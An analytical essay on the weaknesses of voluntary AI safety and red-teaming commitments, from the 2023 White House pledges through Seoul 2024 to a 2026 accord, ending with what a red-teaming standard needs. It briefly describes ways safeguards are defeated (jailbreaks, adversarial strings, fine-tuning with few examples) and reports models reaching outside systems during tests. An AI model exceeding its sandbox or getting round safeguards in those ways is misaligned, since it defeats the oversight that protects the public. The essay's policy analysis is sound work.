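# Why voluntary AI safety and red-teaming commitments fall short of binding, specific rules

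## The 2023 promises and the case against them

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies about how they will test, secure and report on their systems. No law requires companies to make or keep these promises. The best-known set dates from 21 July 2023, when the leaders of seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

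The companies agreed to test their models before release, guard model weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned) against theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models can and cannot do. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and governments, study harms such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

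A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in July 2023. The commitments about particular models covered only models more powerful than those already released at that time. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find its failures before others do. A red-teamer might pose as a criminal and try to coax a chatbot into helping with a cyberattack, then tell the developer which approaches worked.

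The White House did not present the promises as sufficient. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden called them real and concrete but said that managing the risks would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the text of the commitments, calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, said in an interview that the administration would use every federal lever to enforce the promises, but also that "we do need legislation". Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), which reported the interview, added that the White House had no exact plan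 for making a company keep its promises.

The White House said Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI built on the promises. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but nobody formally canceled the promises.

### Three objections

Criticism came within days, much of it at a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, commended the promises in his opening statement but also called them "unspecific and unenforceable". Near the end of the hearing, he said that red-teaming was an example of how "voluntary nonspecific commitments are insufficient", that the details were "tremendously important", and that under economic pressure "companies can cut corners". These remarks contain three claims, which need different evidence.

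One objection is that the promises were not specific. Blumenthal pointed out that, for some of the most serious dangers, the companies had promised only to pay attention to the problem. Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, gave the companies some credit for "reasonably detailed statements of intent", but found the text vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who testified at the hearing, thought the seven companies probably disagreed about what a dangerous system was, and wanted the government to define it. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, its researcher Tim Fist applauded the promises. He also wanted a way for companies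 to prove that they had kept them.

Anyone can check this objection against the text, and a year later there was a practical illustration. The companies had promised to reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses, usually through "bug bounties", which are cash prizes for finding flaws. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the bounty programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get round a model's safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies' safety work, said that even a programme with many such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment". The wording was not equally loose everywhere. It names self-replication, a model's capacity to copy itself, as a subject for red-teaming, and that was definite enough for Transformer to report that Microsoft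 and Meta did not appear to test for it. (Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor.)

Another claim is that the value of a promise to red-team depends on its details. Blumenthal illustrated this with two companies that could both report having red-teamed their models for biological risk. Anthropic had spent many months working with biosecurity experts to test whether its model Claude 2 could help someone misuse biology. Another company, which he did not name, had basically used graduate students for the same task.

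The commitments left much else open. Seamans, in *Making Sense of Tech Companies’ AI Commitments to the White House*, asked which outside parties would do the testing, whether the government would certify them, what criteria they would use to judge a product safe, and how long they would have. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the companies had not said how the results would affect a release. The commitments did not require senior managers to see the findings before deciding whether to launch, or specify whether outside experts would test the finished model or an earlier version that further training might change.

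Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed at the hearing that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but he was wary of making the requirements permanent. He said a test can look reliable and later turn out to have missed the behaviour it was meant to find, even when everyone involved had good intentions, so he wanted a process that could drop bad tests as people learned more. He also warned that without ways to measure the risk, a regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". A law that required red-teaming but left its content open would have the same defect as the voluntary promises, while one that fixed the content too early might lock in tests that do not work.

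Better drafting would not answer Blumenthal's remark about cutting corners. Careful testing takes time, and a company that holds back a product to finish its tests may lose customers to a rival that skips them. If nobody can impose a penalty, the promise is weakest when keeping it would lose the company the most business. Blumenthal compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Morar and Trivedi made the narrower point that, without target dates, little would compel companies to put public transparency first amid "fiercely competitive product development cycles". Senator Mark Warner of Virginia complained, in his office's *Statement of U.S. Sen. Mark R. Warner on White House Action* (2023), that AI vendors talked of safety while rushing out products open to exploitation and misuse. In *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, O'Brien and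 Miller (2023) quoted James Steyer, who heads the nonprofit Common Sense Media, as saying that the technology industry's record shows many companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed a remedy for this incentive at the hearing. He wanted the government to take any system that broke certain rules off the market until its maker could show that the system would not break them again. He argued that the risk of going out of business would give companies a strong reason to understand their products before release. In an exchange about data privacy, he answered "No" when asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he took the same position on safety.

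In July 2023 the argument from competition was mostly a forecast. It drew on the history of social media and general reasoning about incentives, because the signatories had had only four days to keep or break their commitments.

### The case for promises

Defenders of the promises compared them with the alternatives at the time. Congress had passed nothing comparable, while the companies said they would start at once. Even in Europe, where a comprehensive AI law was well advanced, leaders saw that companies would have to make voluntary commitments before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023). Amodei told the senators that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks, and on that timeline even a good law would come too late if it took five years.

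Promises are also easy to revise. Zients called the technology "a moving target" and spoke of working out the next round of commitments as it changed. Bengio likewise said at the hearing that nobody could yet write into law every protection that would be needed in one, two or three years, but he concluded that the country needed an agile regulatory agency. The need for flexibility is therefore more an argument against a rigid statute than an argument for promises, since promises are only one way to stay flexible.

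The strongest argument for voluntary promises is that they let governments see a policy in practice before they legislate. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) develops this argument for one kind of promise: if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the company will delay the model if they are not ready. Companies that adopt such commitments voluntarily test and build agreement on a framework that regulators might later enforce. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), released in the same month as the White House announcement, took a similar position, arguing that self-regulation alone would likely be insufficient for frontier models but might help build the infrastructure for formal regulation.

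Some critics accepted part of this. Blumenthal told the hearing that the promises showed the goals of security testing and transparency could be achieved without stifling innovation. Three days after complaining about rushed products, Senator Mark Warner acknowledged in a letter to Biden that the commitments "can materially reduce a range of security and safety risks" (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2023). Fist added that seven signatures achieved a lot, because those companies included most of the organisations with the expertise and supercomputers to build a frontier model.

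But the value of a trial run depends partly on what follows it, and Ee and O'Brien questioned from the start whether the promises would help or hinder regulation. The federal record since then is not encouraging. In August 2026, a press release from Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), still described the government's pre-release review of frontier models as a voluntary framework. The next month, six companies signed a new set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Binding laws have come from the European Union and American states.

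### Vague or specific, voluntary or binding

Blumenthal's phrase "voluntary nonspecific commitments" combines two properties, either of which can occur without the other. A commitment is voluntary when no law backs it. The alternative is a binding rule, a legal duty that a public authority or a court can enforce with a penalty or an order. A commitment or rule is specific to the extent that it states who must do what, by when and to what threshold, and what evidence will show that they did it. In AI, both voluntary commitments and binding rules exist in specific and nonspecific forms.

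| | Vague | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | The 2023 promise to give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks when red-teaming | An if-then commitment of the kind Carnegie Endowment describes: if a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must have no easy way to get that help from it |
| **Binding** | The duty in the EU's AI Act to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models | The duty in the same Act to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model meets the Act's test for high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ computing operations in training |

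Both binding examples come from one law, which shows that a legislature can define one duty loosely and another exactly. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) is about the choice between general principles and specific rules for frontier AI. Specificity also comes in degrees. The if-then example fixes a trigger and a response, but someone still has to decide what counts as an "easy way" and which test would show that a novice could succeed.

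The 2023 promises were voluntary and, in large part, vague, so it is hard to tell which of the two caused their failures. The bug bounties that left out jailbreaks are an example. If Congress had copied the companies' sentence about bounties into a statute and attached a large fine, the companies could have run the same programmes and argued that they were obeying the law, because the sentence does not mention jailbreaks. A court or regulator might in time have read it more strictly, as courts do with duties like "reasonable care", and that is a real advantage of law over a promise. Still, it would have been quicker to write a more specific sentence, which a company could have done in a voluntary promise.

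The clearest evidence against voluntariness itself would be a company that made a precise promise, broke it when a rival's launch was near, and faced no consequences. The argument for binding rules would still need some evidence that companies keep equally precise legal duties more reliably. Vagueness also makes compliance harder to measure. Wang, Huang and colleagues developed their own detailed rubric to score the 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

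Voluntary promises tend to be vague in practice, because companies that help write their own promises have a reason to keep them loose. Outsiders can more easily show that a company has broken a precise one. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected in 2023 that the list covered problems "comfortable to business as usual". AI Now Institute's *Top tech firms commit to AI safeguards amid fears* records that she expected a wider public debate to raise issues that companies "almost certainly won't voluntarily commit to", because these might affect their business models. If she is right, critics can improve voluntary promises only so far by asking for more detail, since companies will be precise where precision restricts them little, and anything further will require a law.

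## What the promises say, clause by clause

A reader can assess a promise by asking who must act, what they must do, by when, to what threshold, what evidence will show that they did it, and what happens to them if they don't. Good answers to the first five questions make the promise specific. Only the last concerns whether it is binding.

Below are the answers for four of the eight 2023 commitments, in the wording that the White House published that July.

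| | Red-teaming | Security of model weights | Bug bounties | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acts** | The company, "drawing on independent domain experts" (no number, no test of independence) | The company | The company offers rewards; outsiders look for flaws | The company |
| **What they do** | Internal and external testing, with "significant attention" to five listed areas | Limit access to people "whose job function requires it"; run a "robust" programme to detect insider threats; keep weights in an "appropriately secure environment" | Set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes", or add AI systems to an existing bounty programme | Publish reports on safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks and the results of adversarial testing |
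| **By when** | For "all major public releases" in scope | No date; applies while the weights are unreleased | No date | For "all new significant model public releases" in scope |
| **To what threshold** | None: no result delays or stops a release | Protection consistent with that of the company's "most valuable intellectual property" | None: no list of flaws that count, no minimum reward | None; a company may withhold dangerous-capability results that it would be irresponsible to publish |
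| **Shown by what evidence** | A public account of the company's procedures and test results | None | None, though a bounty programme has to be public to work | The report itself |
| **Consequence of failure** | None | None | None | None |

The red-teaming clause is most precise about subject matter. Its five areas are biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; the effects of systems interacting and using tools; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. Some entries include more detail. For cyber capabilities, testers should consider whether a model helps people discover vulnerabilities, exploit them or use them in an operation. A company that never examined one of the five areas has failed to do something it promised, and an outsider can see this from its test reports.

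The phrase "significant attention" does not define how hard a company must look, so both companies in Blumenthal's comparison, the one with biosecurity experts and the one with graduate students, could claim to have given it. The clause also leaves out which attacker the testers should imitate, one of several details that a red-teaming standard has to specify. The companies say they "understand" that robust red-teaming is essential to good products and public confidence, but they do not promise that their own will be robust. They promise to develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime", and a company could keep that promise for a long time without finishing the regime.

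The July document's red-teaming commitment is also vague about timing, because it requires red-teaming only "for" major releases and doesn't state that the testers must finish before release. The introduction gives companies a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", which naturally reads as requiring testing before release. The reporting clause comes closest to settling the order, since it mentions adversarial tests of a model's "fitness for deployment".

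The clause on model weights has a different weakness, because outsiders could not verify it even if every word were precise. Its access rule is fairly exact, and an auditor with the company's access logs and staff list could check whether only people who need the weights can reach them. But the company does not have to show anyone the logs. For other protections, the standard is how the company protects its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that guards its secrets badly may guard its weights badly too.

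The bug bounty clause lets a company choose among several forms of program, any of which satisfies the commitment. It doesn't require the company to fix reported flaws or respond to the reports. Companies were also able to exclude jailbreaks because the clause gives "unsafe behaviors" as an example of a weakness but doesn't require that any particular behaviour qualify for a reward.

Public reporting is the easiest of the four to check, because a missing report is evidence that the company broke its promise. The clause lists the main contents, so a reader can check a report against it. It also has a sensible exemption for details that could do harm, such as how a model helped someone make a pathogen. But the company decides when the exemption applies and does not have to disclose that it left something out.

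The remaining commitments also mix specific and vague terms. The one on marking AI-generated content is detailed in places. The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user, and the default voices of AI assistants are exempt. Yet the commitment applies to systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed", with no date for developing one, so each company controls when its duty begins. On information sharing, the companies would only "work toward" exchanging what they know, but they would also "establish or join a forum" for doing so, and somebody can verify whether they have. The research commitment includes a promise to commit "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, though it is hard to say what would break that promise.

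### Which models counted

A clause near the top of each 2023 document limits the promises further. In the July document, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which a second group of companies joined in September, instead sets the bar at the "current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

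Under the July wording, a company that trailed the leaders could release one new model after another without any of them being in scope. The September wording suited such companies better because it compared a new model with the company's own best model, which a new release surpasses whenever the company makes real progress.

But each clause covers some releases that the other leaves out. The September clause refers to the best model a company has *produced*, even if the company hasn't released it. If a company kept a very strong model in-house and sold a weaker one that still beat everything on the market, the July clause would cover that release but the September clause would not.

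Some releases fall outside both. Suppose that in October 2023 a company sells the most powerful model available and releases a cheaper one. The new model scores slightly below the flagship on most tests, but it has tools the flagship lacks for running code, browsing the web and operating other software. It exceeds neither the industry's frontier nor the company's own best model.

| Release | July clause | September clause |
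|---|---|---|
| Stronger than anything on the market and anything its maker has built | In scope | In scope |
| The best model yet from a company that trails its rivals | Out of scope | In scope |
| Stronger than anything on the market, but weaker than a model its maker keeps in-house | In scope | Out of scope |
| Cheaper and slightly weaker than its maker's flagship, with new tool access | Out of scope | Out of scope |

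The result in the last row is odd, because "system interaction and tool use" is one of the five areas in the red-teaming clause. The drafters recognised that tools could make a model dangerous, but they made the duty to test for that danger depend on the model's overall power. A model that can carry out some steps of an intrusion poses a different risk from a slightly more powerful chatbot that can only write about one.

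A strict reader could dispute this result by arguing that the scope clause does not apply to the commitment's opening sentence, which promises red-teaming of "models or systems" without mentioning particular models. The reader could also argue that the tools make the cheaper product "overall more powerful." Neither document contains a measure of power, such as a benchmark score or an amount of computing, that would settle the argument, and the company would interpret its own promise.

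The word "current" in the July text is also ambiguous. It might refer to the frontier in July 2023, which the document illustrates with a list of released models including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In that case the threshold is fixed, and a cheap model released in 2026 could easily exceed it. If "current" instead means the frontier on the day of each release, the threshold rises as the frontier advances, and most releases fall below it. Two honest companies could therefore count very different numbers of their own models as covered.

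The September White House text has other qualifications that the July text lacks. Companies must give significant attention to the five areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". That is reasonable for an image generator, which doesn't need to be tested for self-replication, but the company decides what is relevant, possibly before any test has shown what the model can do. The September text also adds the phrase "consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations" to its references to red-teaming and information sharing. Companies write many of their own contracts, so a confidentiality agreement with a customer or supplier might limit what they share.

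### The Seoul commitments

The next major set of promises was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The companies included most of the large American developers and, as the UK government stressed, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. This time, each company promised to publish its own safety framework, which would set thresholds for severe risks and explain what the company would do as a model approached or crossed them.

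The text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set a deadline for the frameworks, which were due by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. This part of the promise was easy to check because it did not depend on interpreting vague wording. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published policies in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* in March 2025. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories, although xAI's policy was still a draft. METR separately listed the signatories that had not yet published a policy.

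The Seoul commitments also cover thresholds, which the 2023 red-teaming clause had left out, but they let each company choose its own. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", explain how they had chosen them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A note at the end adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

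The text allows several kinds of threshold, which differ greatly in precision. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which describe what a system can do, from risk thresholds, which state how much risk is too much. Its example of a risk threshold is a limit of Y percentage points on how much an AI system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals will cause X amount of economic damage. Once X and Y are set, two people who agree on the estimates must agree on whether the system has crossed the threshold, though reliable estimates may be very hard to get. A company could satisfy the Seoul commitments with a threshold of that kind or with a paragraph of description.

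In practice, companies mostly tied their commitments to model capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes if-then policies under which a company protects a model's weights more closely and adds safeguards against misuse as the model nears a dangerous capability. If those measures are not enough, the company halts development or deployment.

That last element comes from the firmest sentence in the Seoul text: "In the extreme," companies will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. This commits companies to an action under a stated condition, which none of the 2023 commitments did. A company that keeps the promise may have to shelve a product it has already paid to build.

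The company still sets the threshold, tests the model, and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a 2025 publication from Oxford, warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. It therefore recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. Under the Seoul text, companies take input from their home governments "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times. They promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to the framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can keep this promise by saying so. Companies may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets.

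The Seoul text commits companies to stopping a dangerous model, but it gives no one the power to fine a company that releases a model above its own threshold, or to withdraw that model.

The Seoul commitments are somewhat wider in scope than those of July 2023. They cover general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a model that only equals the leader is covered. The hypothetical cheaper release probably remains outside, since it is slightly weaker than the flagship. But because the definition includes systems as well as models, critics have a stronger argument than under either 2023 clause that the release's tools bring it within scope.

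The forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* called the Seoul commitments "more real than almost all other possible kinds of commitments", but complained that people paid almost no attention to what the existing safety frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement as an important step but told Tech Monitor (2024) that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

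### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Before the accord, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside systems during tests (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

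The six companies agreed to "four layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes them at length:

- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or accessing technical systems "in unintended ways".
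- **An internal team.** It checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outside body independently assesses the same controls.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company deals with the issues they find.

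The accord is clearer than the 2023 text about who does what inside a company. It also covers the cheaper model with new tools better, because its internal controls apply to the companies' "models", whether or not each is stronger than the last, and unwanted access to technical systems is a risk that new tools increase.

It is much less clear about what counts as good performance. The controls must be "robust", a word the 2023 commitments also used, and the auditor assesses whether they are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended. If it designed an alarm to go off only when a model attacked a bank, an auditor could truthfully report that the alarm worked without addressing attacks on hospitals. The audit reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish them, whereas the 2023 signatories had promised public reports that included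 test results.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but House Speaker Mike Johnson, standing with him, described its contents as "commitments that are voluntary", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. On enforcement, Trump said the companies had too much at stake to fail and would be "policing each other". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced an enforcement mechanism. The signatories were also less committed to future law than the 2023 text, which had called itself a first step toward binding obligations. They said only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

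Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed the text. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), drawing on reports by Semafor and Politico, traces the accord to Mark Zuckerberg, who circulated a draft before the lunch and whose company, Meta, would have to keep the promises. Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support, and administration officials helped shape the wording.

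At first the accord had no timetable. In October the administration's new AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Dates followed on 3 December, when the task force met the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

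The deadline for the board committee is softer. Companies "will aim" to have one meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company whose committee met in March could still say it had aimed for January.

These dates improve the accord because anyone can check whether a company has met them. On 1 January 2027 a journalist can ask all six companies who their auditors are, and a company without an answer will have missed its deadline. Three months earlier, it could have replied that the work was under way. But the dates created no fine and gave no official the power to order a late company to comply. General laws against deceiving customers may apply to such promises, but if so, they already applied before the dates were added.

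Much of the audit is also undefined. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December, meet its own deadline, and release several models before receiving any findings. The schedule also doesn't specify what access the auditors get or what standard they apply. Even their task is unclear. In September it was to assess whether a company's controls worked, but in the December statement it is to "monitor model safety", which could mean examining the models themselves. The minimum standards due in January are *internal*, so six companies can set six different minimums and all meet the deadline.

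### Why so much was left open

Some of the vagueness was deliberate, for a respectable reason. The 2023 signatories said in the red-teaming commitment that evaluating model safety was "an open area of scientific inquiry". Amodei's worry about locking in bad tests applies to promises as well as laws. The Seoul text likewise lets companies change their approach because of the "evolving state of the science", provided they publish the changes and their reasons.

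Later experience supports this for thresholds. Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that more than a year after Seoul, Anthropic described itself in its safety framework as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Anthropic kept a list of particular chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, but shared it only with selected organisations. If a company with a published framework and a strong interest in the subject was uncertain, a government official writing a number in July 2023 would probably have been guessing.

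Immature science explains the other gaps much less well. A company does not need a better theory of model evaluation to promise that testing will end before a release, set a deadline for opening a bounty programme, or require fixes for the flaws the programme finds. Immature science may partly explain the gap on evidence, since researchers may disagree about what a convincing red-teaming result looks like, but a company can always record how many testers it used and for how long. The accord's signatories gave no dates in September, but nine weeks later they gave several, including a 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor, which did not depend on any scientific discovery.

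The need for agreement is probably the better explanation for those gaps. Companies with different products and different views of the danger will all sign a sentence that each can read in its own way. Zuckerberg described the accord as one "that the whole industry could come to", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called it "deliberately light-touch". Even so, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the accord's balance to Rugaber and colleagues because he saw it as leaving room for innovation, including in making models safer. That argument is strongest for letting companies choose their *methods*, and it doesn't justify leaving an audit's finishing date open.

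## What a red-teaming standard has to specify

A red-teaming standard sets out in writing how testers must run an exercise, judge its results and report them. The companies that promised in July 2023 to red-team their models had no such standard to follow, so each could decide what counted as red-teaming.

Three months later, President Biden's October 2023 executive order (Federal Register, 2023) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under the order's definition, this testing "often" takes place in a controlled environment with the developer's help, and dedicated teams using adversarial methods do it "most often". The flaws could be anything from discriminatory outputs to the risk of misuse.

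Almost any testing fits this definition. Both companies in Blumenthal's comparison would have met it, and so would a single engineer who spent an afternoon trying to make a chatbot swear. The definition does not specify which attacker the testers should imitate, how long they should try, what would count as a failure or what should happen after one.

The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. It also required developers of the largest models to tell the government how their models had performed in red-team tests that followed NIST's guidance. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The reporting duty was binding,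 but nobody had specified the test, so a company that had tested for none of these risks had no results to report.

### What testers were doing

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers, and found no consensus on the scope of red-teaming, its structure or the criteria for judging it. The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models that volunteers attacked at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in 2023.

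Some teams ran a single round of tests, while others used each round to decide what to examine next. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two of the companies described six or seven months of red-teaming before release. Most exercises looked for broad problems, such as "harmful" behaviour, and a few looked for narrower ones, such as risks to national security. All six exercises exposed problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model.

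Feffer and colleagues also read the public comments that NIST received on its task under the order. Even companies experienced in red-teaming asked for concrete guidance. Google complained that people often used the term as a "catch-all", which was "confusing and potentially counter-productive". Companies and civil society groups disagreed about outside testers. Google wanted NIST to require or recommend them only "where necessary and technologically feasible", but didn't explain how to assess feasibility. Mozilla stressed the need for independent red-teaming and auditing.

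In all six exercises the survey examined, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The survey objects to companies and officials offering red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern. It proposes a bank of questions for use before, during and after an exercise. These include which version of the model the team will test, what level of risk is acceptable, how much computing power the testers have, who will see the report and who is responsible for fixing the problems. The questions have no required answers, so a company could answer them all honestly and still have run a weak test, although anyone who read the answers would know the test was weak.

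That survey covers only the practices that companies chose to publish, up to early 2024. Later surveys have found much the same variety. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on conventional cybersecurity red teams. None of the AI papers reported a planning stage before the attack. Cybersecurity teams use that stage to agree on "rules of engagement", which set out what they may attack and how. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also reports that red-teaming of generative AI is fragmented and lacks standard methods, but it takes this from earlier literature reviews, so it adds little independent evidence.

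The newest survey, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions to testers varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, definitions of harm and time limits. One team told its testers to "make the AI behave badly", while another gave them a named risk area with its own list of subcategories. Two exercises that test the same system for the same kind of harm may therefore have almost nothing else in common. Some of this variety is expected, because 190 of the 228 entries describe automated methods, and researchers usually want a new method to differ from existing ones. But it also means that a reader in November 2026 could infer little more from the word "red-teaming" about what a company had done than a reader in July 2023 could.

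### The details, and what goes wrong without them

A threat model describes the goal, skill, access, time and money of the attacker that a test assumes. Some papers in the 2024 survey assumed an attacker who could only type prompts. Others assumed one who could tamper with a model's training data, or who had enough computing power to search automatically for strings of text that defeat its safeguards. If a company reports only that its testers failed to get dangerous help, a reader cannot tell whether the model would resist a professional criminal or only an amateur. Testers without a clear target also tend to test whatever is easy. In an early Anthropic exercise, some crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to the same risk area because it readily produced harmful answers.

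The standard also has to specify which version of the model red-teamers attack. Tests with the safeguards off measure what someone could do with the model after stealing it or getting round its defences, while tests with the safeguards on measure what an ordinary customer could get from it. A company that reports one of these without saying which may badly mislead its readers. The software around the model also matters. OpenAI told NIST that it would red-team ChatGPT again when it changed the product's interface, even if the underlying model stayed the same. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, complain that most teams examine the model alone and overlook failures that arise when it interacts with users and other systems. Even a test of the released version has limits if customers can retrain the model. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices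 in AI development*, cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples broke a model's safeguards.

Blumenthal's comparison between biosecurity experts and graduate students shows why testers' skill matters, but skilled testers also need independence and access. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that employees may not be free to refuse an assignment, and that a non-disclosure agreement may stop them from raising concerns in public. Outsiders are more likely to recommend blocking a release, but they often have no power to block one, as Feffer and colleagues noted in 2024. An expert who can use only the public chat window cannot test what a thief with the model's weights could do. A standard that required only "qualified experts" would let a company hire excellent testers and then limit their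 independence and access so that they found little.

What a clean result means depends on how long the testers had and how many attempts they made. Suppose a trick for getting past a model's safeguards works once in a thousand tries. If each attempt is independent, a team that makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it work, and a team that makes 3,000 has about a 95% chance. The first team could truthfully announce that it had found no failures, even though the trick would succeed about a thousand times in a million attempts by the public. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2026, time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

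The 2024 question bank has no question about isolating the test environment, probably because chatbots of the time could do little outside a conversation. Isolation matters much more for agents, models that use tools and carry out many steps on their own. To test whether an agent can break into a computer network, testers tell it to try, so somebody has to make sure it can reach only the intended target. Otherwise it may reach outside systems, as models did during tests in the 2026 incidents. A standard should therefore name who checks the connections before a run, who watches the run and who can stop it.

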